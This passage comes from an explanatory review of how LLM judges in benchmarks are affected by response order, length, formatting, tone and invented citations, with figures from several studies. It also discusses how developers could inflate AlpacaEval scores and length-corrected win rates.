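| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Not all of this is noise, because the prompt told judges to decide for each task how much each criterion should count, and a judge that did so would not fit an equation with fixed weights. Unreadable scores probably account for some of the rest. But the weights make no difference when one response is better on every criterion, so varying them can hardly explain a figure near 90%. DeepSeek-R1-32B seems to have reached most of its verdicts in a way that its own criterion scores do not reflect. All four judges are also well behind current models, and the study does not show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would perform.

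The problem is not visible in the final ranking. After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. Each rating combines a model's results on 500 prompts, so unpredictable errors largely cancel out, and there are only about a dozen ratings to explain.

Feuer and colleagues regard this apparent stability as an illusion. That is partly unfair, since the benchmark uses 500 prompts so that random errors cancel out, and a ranking can be sound even if many single verdicts are not. But if a judge systematically departs from the rubric, for example by giving extra credit for something it never mentions, the error does not cancel out. It affects the ratings, and the narrow margins of error around them do not reflect it.

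### Position bias

Position bias is a judge model's systematic tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers can measure it without knowing which response is better by giving the judge the same two responses in both orders. If the judge picks whichever response comes first both times, its choice depends on position.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues made an especially hard version of this test by having GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's opening questions twice, which gave pairs of responses of very similar quality. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Nearly all of the inconsistent verdicts from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and most of GPT-4's, favoured the first response. Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so it was also reacting to the label "Assistant A".

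By late 2026 the bias had almost vanished from some judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven LLM judges on 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They sent every prompt twice unchanged and once with the responses swapped, because a judge may change its mind even when nothing in the prompt has changed. Their measure, the excess, is

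share of verdicts changed by swapping − share changed by repetition.

If swapping the order of the two responses changes 15 verdicts in 100, and repeating the comparison in the same order changes 9, the excess is 6 verdicts in 100. The two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had excesses of 37 and 21. None of the five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had an excess above 6.

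Two other studies from 2026 are less reassuring. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges released by April. On MT-Bench, they measured how far the share of wins for the response shown first was from one half. The results ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Even large recent models differed considerably, with 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.094 for DeepSeek V3.2.

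*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that verdicts changed with the order of the responses much more often. Four models summarised 200 *Guardian* science articles, each in about a tenth of the article's length, and four judges compared the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts.

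In that study, the favoured position depended on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article. Benchmark designers could therefore reverse the bias by moving the article.

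### Why the measurements differ

The studies used different pairs, judges and measures, which helps explain why their results differ. For the two judges that appear in both Norman and colleagues' study and Zarei and colleagues' study, the table gives the share of verdicts that changed after a swap. JudgeBench is a set of response pairs, each labeled to show which response is objectively correct.

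| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Summaries, article first | Summaries, article last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 28.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.2% | 11.5% | 25.2% | 23.7% |

The comparison is rough because the prompts and the rules on ties differed. But GPT-4o-mini's flip rate more than triples from one column to another, so no single figure describes a judge's position bias.

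Much of the variation comes from how close the two responses are in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges compare school texts that people had already rated, and sorted the pairs by the gap between the ratings. On one collection, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Zarei and colleagues compared summaries of the same article at the same length, so many of their pairs were probably close in quality. The pairs whose verdicts changed with the order were hardly more alike in wording than the others, but this does not contradict Brocai and Becker, because two texts can be worded differently and still be similar in quality.

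The Bradley-Terry formula shows why flipped verdicts on close pairs distort a ranking less. If the coefficients of two items differ by 0.1, the stronger should win 52.5% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker hardly conflicts with the ranking. With a difference of 3, the stronger should win 95% of the time, and a verdict for the weaker is strong evidence of an error.

Brocai and Becker found that Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs in the same collection, while GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78%. Yet their rankings correlated with the human one almost equally, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across the judges they tested, consistency on the furthest pairs predicted ranking quality well (0.90), but overall consistency predicted it too weakly to rule out chance.

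This is somewhat reassuring for a benchmark that has to tell strong models from weak ones, but much less so for one that ranks the five best models in the world, where most pairs are close. Brocai and Becker make the same point, though they worked with school texts rather than chat models' responses.

The results also depend on the judges. Five of Lukassen and colleagues' judges were newer than any in the other two studies, and these five explained their verdicts. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of several models, which may have made those models look more biased than they are in normal use.

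The measures also capture different things. Suppose a judge chooses the first position in both orders on 10% of pairs and the second position in both orders on another 10%. Its flip rate is 20%, but the share of wins for the first position is exactly one half. In Norman and colleagues' data, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B had almost the same flip rate on MT-Bench, 18.1% and 18.9%. But MiniMax's measured lean towards one position was 0.020 and Qwen's was 0.192, because MiniMax's flips largely cancelled out while Qwen's mostly favoured one position. The excess that Lukassen and colleagues used also differs because it leaves out the changes that would have happened without a swap.

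### What swapping and ties repair

Showing the judge each pair in both orders cancels the advantage a response gets from its position. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first on 30% of pairs, and on the other 70% prefers the tested model's response 60% of the time. If the baseline's response always comes first, the tested model wins 42% of comparisons. If the tested model's response always comes first, it wins 72%. The average of the two orders is 57%, which is above 50%, as it should be, but below 60% because the pairs the judge decided by position now count as draws.

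Arena-Hard-Auto counts the verdicts from both orders. Zheng and colleagues were stricter, counting a win only if the judge preferred the same response both times and a tie otherwise. Both methods double the number of judgments, and neither can recover a preference that the judge didn't have. Telling the judge to ignore the order avoids the extra judgments but isn't enough. Lukassen and colleagues' prompts included that instruction, and the older judges still showed a strong bias.

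A tie option gives the judge a way to handle close pairs, but adding it alone often increased disagreement between the two orders. This happened in six of the eight combinations that Zarei and colleagues tested. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's disagreement rose from 27% to 39%. Outright reversals fell to 13%, but on another 26% of pairs the judge called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other.

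The tie option worked much better when the judge scored each criterion separately and wrote an analysis of the summaries before comparing them. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement under separate scoring fell from 82% with neither the tie option nor the analysis to 36% with both. But across the eight combinations, the judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same summary in both orders on only 9% to 29%. A benchmark that uses this method would therefore need more prompts to separate two models. It is also unclear whether the remaining verdicts are better, because the study did not compare them with human opinions.

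### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

Developers often run a judge again on the same prompts, which is a useful check of its repeatability. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, but sometimes only 70% at temperature 1.

A repeatable judge can still be a poor one. A judge that always chose the first response would score a perfect 1 for repeatability. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of the 17 judges for which Norman and colleagues report repeatability, but it also had the strongest position bias. They therefore recommend measuring both properties and distrusting a judge that is very repeatable but strongly biased.

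Typed decision models, the newest kind of judge, show the same pattern. They return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, which makes them far cheaper than ordinary judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight. Six repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the 439 questions, a higher rate than any of the LLM judges, but all eight had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24. Averaging each model's probabilities over both orders removed that bias and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

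A judge can pass both tests and still give verdicts that don't reflect the quality the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, a judge that always chose the longer of two responses would give the same verdict on every repetition and in either order.

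## Do judge models prefer longer answers?

In 2023, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer of two responses, at least in creative writing. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had a small model write 100 answers to each of three MT-Bench prompts, including a request for a blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt in both orders. It chose the longer answer more often as the gap in word count grew, and almost always when the gap was large.

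This doesn't prove length bias, a preference for the longer of two equally good responses, because the longer blog posts may have been better. Saito and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on conversations that people had already rated. People also tended to choose the longer response, and when they did, GPT-4 usually agreed. When they chose the shorter one, GPT-4 often still chose the longer. Saito and colleagues based a bias measure on the gap between a judge's rates of agreement with people in these two cases. For example, agreement rates of 85% and 52% give a gap of 0.33. The measure was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

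Another way to rule out quality as the explanation is to lengthen a response without adding anything. Zheng and colleagues did this by repeating some of the items in answers that were lists. Saito and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the repetitive list more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. So GPT-4 rarely preferred crude repetition, but it still tended to favour longer answers in ordinary text. The direction of this preference also varied with the task. In another early study, GPT-4 gave shorter summaries higher marks for faithfulness and coverage when it graded them one at a time.

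### Verbose answers on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's makers randomised the order of the two responses but didn't control for length, because people also tended to prefer longer answers in the data they had analysed. That was defensible until developers began to compete for places on the leaderboard. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how much developers could gain from longer answers. They ran several models on the benchmark's 805 prompts with no extra instruction, with an instruction to give as much detail as possible, and with one to be as concise as possible without omitting anything necessary. The table gives five models' win rates before and after the length correction explained in the next part. The baseline is GPT-4 Turbo with no extra instruction.

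| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Verbose | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

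Changing one sentence in the prompt, which told the model how verbose to be, shifted GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points. Claude 2.1 normally ranked below Mixtral, but when told to be verbose, it scored well above Mixtral's standard result. A developer could therefore overtake a competitor by making its model wordier, without improving it.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

The correction is an answer to a hypothetical question: how often would the model win if its responses were as long as the baseline's? Dubois and colleagues estimate this with a logistic regression. For a tested model m, a baseline b and a prompt x, the probability that the judge prefers m is

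σ[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ],

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

The difference θₘ − θ_b is the general gap in strength between the two models, much like the difference between two Bradley-Terry coefficients. In the length term, Δ is the length of the tested model's response minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length is linked to verdicts for this model. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each additional paragraph matters less than the one before. In the last term, γₓ is the prompt's difficulty for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b is the effect of that difficulty on this comparison. This term makes the other estimates more precise by accounting for some of the variation between prompts, but it doesn't correct for anything.

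Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each prompt once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the remaining parameters separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the published scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts. The baseline's win rate against itself is still 50%.

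Suppose that two models are equally good, so that the strength and prompt terms are zero. If φ is 0.8 and the tested model's response is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The predicted win rate is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.61)) ≈ 65%.

Setting the length term to zero gives a win rate of 50%, which is correct for equal models. Doubling the extra length would raise the uncorrected win rate only to about 68%. If the tested model were somewhat weaker, with a strength term of −0.4, its uncorrected win rate would still be 55%, but its corrected win rate would be 40%.

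On the real leaderboard, the correction cut the swing in GPT-4 Turbo's score from 41 points to about 10. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though that comparison covered only 38 models and the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena, which Dubois and colleagues call a silver standard, is also an imperfect reference because its visitors may favor longer answers too.

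The changes in rank suggest that some developers had benefited from the bias. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The largest losses were among open models trained on preferences. One Mistral-based model, whose responses were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's weak responses to a few characters and leave the strong ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict many more wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's responses, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

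### Padding and information

A longer response may repeat itself, or it may contain something useful that the shorter one lacks. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these possibilities in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They describe a response's quality as the sum of its desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and its information mass, which is the amount of information it contains.

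The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo compare altered responses with its own ordinary ones. A response pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information, lost more often than it won. Responses full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, although the researchers kept their information mass close to that of the originals. But when they asked for comprehensive answers, these beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. A prompt asking for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval win rate from 50% to 70%. The judge was therefore reacting to something that usually comes with length, not to the word count itself.

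It is less clear whether the extra information makes an answer better. Hu and colleagues measured information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is given the prompt. By this measure, an unpredictable fact that nobody needs counts as much as a useful one. A user who asks whether a tweet is offensive may not want a long answer. In one such case from the study, GPT-4 chose a response of several hundred words, while people chose the shorter baseline response.

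Still, the experiment exposes a weakness in the length-controlled win rate. The regression can't separate padding from useful content, because both appear as extra length. Suppose that 0.40 of the 0.61 length term in the earlier example comes from additional advice that users would value, and 0.21 comes from padding. A fair correction would remove only the 0.21, leaving a win rate of about 60%. Setting the whole term to zero gives 50%, which removes an advantage the model deserved. The same problem makes some results in the table hard to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo's concise responses scored 41.9% after the correction, and the 8-point gap below 50% could be leftover bias or a fair penalty for what the short responses omitted.

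Hu and colleagues propose a different remedy, AdapAlpaca, which replaces the fixed baseline response with one of similar length to the tested model's. They used it to examine preference optimisation on three sizes of the model TÜLU 2. The training improved win rates on both versions of the benchmark, but by more on ordinary AlpacaEval, so part of the apparent gain came from longer responses. However, matching lengths doesn't penalise unnecessary length. If a model writes 600 words where 50 would do, its response is compared with one about as long.

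Excess length is easier to measure directly. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as a question about the capital of Australia or a request for a one-line command. For each they fixed the shortest sufficient answer in advance. A model's score on a prompt is

max(0, L − B),

where L is the length of its response in characters and B that of the short answer. Across 76 models, the typical excess varied by about a factor of ten. No judge is involved, so no judge's taste can affect the result. But the score ignores correctness: "Sydney" has fewer characters than "Canberra" and would count as perfectly concise.

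### Conflicting results in 2026

Norman and colleagues concluded that length bias had become a minor concern. For each of their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They recommend that people who validate judges stop prioritizing this bias under standard pairwise comparison instructions, but warn that results could differ with other instructions or tasks.

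The figure is weak evidence. They cite Dubois and colleagues for the method but used a plain Pearson correlation, which doesn't control for response quality. An unbiased judge should show a positive correlation if the longer responses are better on average, and a judge that favors length could show none if they are worse. Values so close to zero in all 21 judges are therefore surprising, especially since chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.014 with 2,391 pairs judged in two orders.

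One possible explanation is an error in how the two orders were combined. If a judge always picks the longer response and the first response is 100 words longer, the length difference is +100 and the first response wins. After the swap, the longer response is second and still wins, so the difference should become −100. Both observations then show a preference for length. But if the software keeps +100 for both orders, the two verdicts cancel out and the correlation is zero, however biased the judge is. Norman and colleagues do not explain how they matched lengths to the swapped verdicts, so it is unclear whether this happened.

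Soumik (2026) made such a mistake in *Judging the Judges* and had to correct his first figures for length bias, because he had confused the longer response with the one in a particular position. His test paired each of 50 responses with a version about 2.8 times as long, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded without adding new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. All five of his judges were among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, so the results can be compared directly.

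| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded version (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The two columns use different scales, but a judge unaffected by length should score near zero in both. Llama 3.3 and the Gemini models clearly do not. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to prefer shorter answers, though its score reflects a margin of six pairs out of 50 and could be chance. Soumik also cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs, so even Claude, which may penalize filler, did not favor shorter answers when they left out useful content.

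The newest judges appear to penalize filler more strongly. Lukassen and colleagues used 500 questions in mathematics and science, each with two correct responses, one clearer than the other. They had GPT-4 Turbo pad one of the two with relevant but redundant sentences. In a problem about the price of a pen, the padded response ends by repeating the price it has just calculated. The table shows the change in the padded response's share of the verdicts, in percentage points.

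| Judge | Weaker response padded | Better response padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding in either response, while all five judges from 2026 penalised it. The penalty is visible almost only in the right-hand column, where the stronger response was padded, because the weaker response won so few verdicts even without padding. An earlier test collection on which the study builds padded only the weaker response, so it would have made the new judges look almost unaffected by length.

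Lukassen and colleagues count the penalty as a bias because their prompt told the judges to ignore length. That is debatable, since redundant sentences make an explanation more tiresome to read, and a person might mark it down for the same reason. However, a judge that switched its verdict ended up preferring a response written to be less clear, and some of these responses were very sloppy. The researchers acknowledge that the rewriting may have changed more than the length.

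Zarei and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their summaries of *Guardian* articles. Before they controlled the length, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge named a winner. On average, the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer, and the correlation between length and verdict was about 0.25.

They then gave every summary a budget of one tenth of its article's length, give or take 10%. When simply asked for a word count, GLM-4.5-Air met the target in only 7% of its first drafts, and even the best of the four models did so in only 60%. A program therefore counted the words in each draft and gave the model the count, the target and the difference. The model revised the summary until it fitted or had been through 100 attempts, a limit that only four of the 800 summaries reached. Under the budget, the longer summary won 57% of decided pairs, the winner was about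 one word longer on average, and the correlation fell to 0.16.

This shows that length, or something that comes with it, strongly affected the first verdicts, but those verdicts may still have been right. An extra 13 words in a short summary can add another finding from the article, and a reader might reasonably prefer the fuller version. Without human ratings, we can't tell how much of the fall from 74% to 57% came from removing bias and how much came from removing useful content.

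### Why the direction changes

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the extra words added almost nothing in the tests by Soumik and by Lukassen and colleagues, but could add facts in the summaries. A judge that consistently rewards additional information and penalises repetition would favour the longer summary and reject the padded explanation.

The effect of length also depends on the judge. Soumik gave all five judges the same padded pairs, so the difference between Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 can't come from the material. GPT-4o was close to neutral in both padding tests. Only Lukassen and colleagues tested judges from the second half of 2026, and only on questions with a definite answer. No one has tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol would reward a long-winded travel plan or letter of advice, the kinds of writing for which benchmarks most need judges.

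A judge's preference for length also matters less when all the models write responses of similar length. In *AudioJudge* (2025), models judged spoken responses to Chatbot Arena prompts. On pairs that people had rated as equal, every judge preferred the longer recording. The judges' ranking of the competing models still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking, because such pairs made up only about a fifth of the data and the extra length did not favour particular models. AlpacaEval was more vulnerable because some developers' models wrote much longer responses than others.

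A benchmark's makers therefore have to measure the effect of length for their own judge and prompts, and can't assume its direction. The AlpacaEval regression can handle either direction, because φ can be negative. If a judge penalizes padding enough to make the length term −0.61, a model that otherwise matches the baseline wins 35% of comparisons, and the correction raises this to 50%. But if the model's responses are padded, the correction removes a penalty that many users would consider fair.

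## Do judge models reward style over correct content?

Surface features such as length, tone, formatting and citations can influence a judge model. This raises the more serious worry that a polished wrong answer might beat a plain correct one. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Style Outweighs Substance* that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. Neither of their two experiments fully supports that conclusion, and both used judges that are now at least two years old.

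### The two experiments

Feuer and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit bias in judges. An explicit bias comes from the judge's instructions, for example an instruction to prefer concise answers. An implicit bias is one the judge applies without being instructed to, or against its instructions. An explicit bias isn't necessarily a fault, because nobody can choose between two responses without valuing some qualities more than others. The researchers want benchmarks to put as many of these preferences as possible into the instructions, where others can criticise them.

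To look for implicit bias, the researchers changed the judge's prompt in Arena-Hard-Auto. The judge compared each response with the baseline's on five criteria and then gave an overall verdict, but the prompt didn't specify how much each criterion should count. They then correlated the tested models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. The table gives the average correlation for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

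| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Oddly, the ranking also placed a post-trained Llama 3 model with only 8 billion parameters above GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues attributed this to the smaller model answering every prompt at length and with bland politeness.

In the second experiment, the researchers altered every response of the top-scoring model, one type of change at a time, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results. To introduce factual errors, the researchers themselves changed one important fact in each response. GPT-4o-mini made the other changes, with instructions to leave the facts alone. Repetitive wording lowered the model's score by 8%, factual errors by 13%, compression by 63% and a sarcastic tone by 96%. A starting win rate of 50% would have fallen to 43.5%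 with an error in every response and to 2% with sarcasm.

### Other explanations

The correlations can't show how much weight the judges gave to style. A judge may form a general impression of a response and let it colour every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. Suppose that the overall score is simply this impression, with a variance of 1, and that each criterion score is the impression plus a random error with variance v. The correlation between the criterion and the overall score is then

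1 / √(1 + v).

This is 0.999 if v is 0.002 and 0.88 if v is 0.29. A judge that gave no weight to style could therefore produce both figures if its style scores followed its general impression more closely than its correctness scores did.

Feuer and colleagues' own data suggest a halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one quality affects its scores for others. They ran a factor analysis on 12,000 GPT-4o judgments to look for a few hidden quantities behind the related scores. The largest factor reflected correctness, completeness and style about equally, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. The published loadings imply that GPT-4o's style and correctness scores correlated at about 0.81, which makes it hard to tell which of the two determined its verdict.

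The style scores may not have measured style as the prompt defined it, either. The prompt asked for varied, creative writing and warned against long lists, generic introductions and stock summaries. Yet a sample response from the top-scoring model, about building a chatbot, opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists mostly of lists and ends with a stock summary. A model that writes like this should score badly on the prompt's style criterion.

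The choice of models probably also raised the correlations. The models ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to several GPT models. Stronger models usually write better and make fewer mistakes, so almost any two good qualities would correlate across such a wide range.

The second experiment avoids these problems by changing the responses directly, but the changes differed greatly in size. In the chatbot example, the factual error affected one line, which now advised the user to format data inconsistently. The sarcastic version changed almost every line, because GPT-4o-mini was told to be rude and jeering and to annoy the reader. It also left out the original's explanation of what each of two PDF libraries was for and only named them. A user might reasonably prefer a response with one bad line to one that mocks her throughout.

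Sarcasm also broke the prompt's written rule that the tone should be friendly unless the user wanted something else. By Feuer and colleagues' definition, then, at least part of the 96% loss came from explicit bias. The compression result is better evidence of implicit bias. According to the prompt, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, yet shortening the responses led to a 63% loss. But the compressed versions left out helpful tips, so the judge may have been right to mark them down.

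The 13% loss is also ambiguous. The judge may have detected the errors and given them too little weight, or it may have missed them, in which case it could still weight correctness properly. Knowing whether the altered responses also lost points for correctness would help distinguish these explanations. Feuer and colleagues tested only Arena-Hard-Auto, and they warn against assuming that every LLM-judged benchmark has the same biases.

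### Formatting

A cleaner test compares two responses that differ only in formatting. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 such pairs, with one response in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other in plain prose. Five judges saw each pair in both orders. As in his length test, the score is a difference in shares, here the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose.

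| Judge | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

With no ties, a score of 0.76 would mean the judge chose Markdown 88% of the time. Telling the judges to analyse the responses step by step before deciding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's to 0.49.

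Some of the preference for Markdown may be reasonable. It was strongest for mathematics, coding and factual questions, where a numbered list can make an answer easier to follow. For creative writing, Claude Sonnet 4 had no preference and GPT-4o favoured plain prose. Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers, and they picked Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time and the other judges 73% to 97%.

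The gap suggests that most of the judges overvalued formatting, but 60 human choices leave a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik ran his tests between April and June 2025, so they don't show how strong the preference is in current judges.

A test of whether style can outweigh correctness has to give the wrong answer the more attractive style, because a preference for Markdown between two equally correct answers only breaks a tie. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for reward models, which developers use to train chat models and which typically give each response a single number instead of a written judgment. It has 1,327 prompts, each with a good response and one that is incorrect or otherwise inappropriate. Both responses come in three styles: brief, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In three of the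 nine possible comparisons per prompt, the bad response has the more elaborate style. On those three, even a leading reward model chose correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement", which makes the explanation wrong. Adding a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

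This is the most direct evidence that style can outweigh correctness. But it comes from 2024 reward models, many of them small, which scored responses without writing any reasoning first. An ordinary judge model can check a claim before it gives a verdict, so the 46.6% figure doesn't apply to judges such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Tone, citations and other cues

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a collection of tests for 12 biases in judge models. Most of the tests change one feature of a comparison that should not affect the verdict (a cue) and count how many verdicts stay the same. A test might add an emotional tone, a made-up citation, or a claim that most people prefer one of the responses.

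In the original tests, the six judges repeated at least 97% of their verdicts on mathematics and science questions when nothing changed, but only 65% to 80% after a change of tone. Citations had a less consistent effect. ChatGPT kept 66% of its verdicts after a citation was added, compared with 91% when nothing changed, while GPT-4 Turbo kept about 85% in both cases. The citation results are doubtful because most of the citations in the data that Ye and colleagues released seem to belong to other questions.

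Ye and colleagues also use "explicit" and "implicit" differently from Feuer and colleagues. They call a bias explicit if the preference appears in the judge's reasoning, and implicit if it affects the verdict without appearing there. One of their judges openly favoured a response for its citations, which were fake. Ye and colleagues would call this bias explicit, but Feuer and colleagues would call it implicit if the judge's instructions never mentioned citations.

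Lukassen and colleagues repeated nine of the tests in October 2026 and wrote new citations for them. The table gives the excess for each cue, which is how many more verdicts per 100 the cue changed than repetition did. It leaves out the tests of position and length.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either response | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
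| Invented citation on the better response | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Invented citation on the weaker response | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Claim that most people prefer the weaker response | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Name of a strong model on the weaker response, and of an old one on the better | 10 | 6 | 1–6 |
| Note about what one assistant likes to eat | 4 | 5 | 1–7 |
| Note that one assistant belongs to a particular group, such as refugees | 4 | 3 | 0–2 |

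The newer judges mostly ignored unsupported claims about the responses. In one case, the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the weaker response, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that popularity doesn't measure accuracy before choosing the better one. But tone and citations affected the judges from 2026 at least as much as they affected most of the older ones.

Another CALM test replaces the better response's reasoning with nonsense but keeps the final answer, so the judge should change its verdict. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to do so in 35 cases out of 100 beyond chance, while the judges from 2026 failed in only 2 to 10. The newer results are encouraging, but a judge could have rejected the nonsense for its style alone. In a problem about the price of a magazine, the new reasoning involved a parallel universe and unicorn horns.

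The tone test used answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry answer, about the price of two cars, begins with a question about whether things really have to be spelled out. The typical judge from 2026 chose the better response 97% of the time before the rewriting, but only 30% of the time when the better response had an emotional tone. A cheerful tone changed 44% of its verdicts, and each of the other three tones changed at least 75%.

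As in the padding test, both responses were meant to be correct and the better one was only clearer, so this may be a less severe case of style outweighing content than it looks. Some of the weaker responses were very casual, such as an explanation that ends "the pen's a dollar, dude", so the judge often had to choose between two unusual styles. An emotional rewrite may also have made the explanation less clear. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, so some may have altered more than the tone. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgments of the same answers could settle this.

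### A cue does harm only on one side

A cue causes wrong verdicts only if it pushes the judge away from the better response. A judge that rewards citations can be misled by one in the weaker response. If the judge instead penalises citations, one in the better response can mislead it, but one in the weaker response makes that judge look more accurate.

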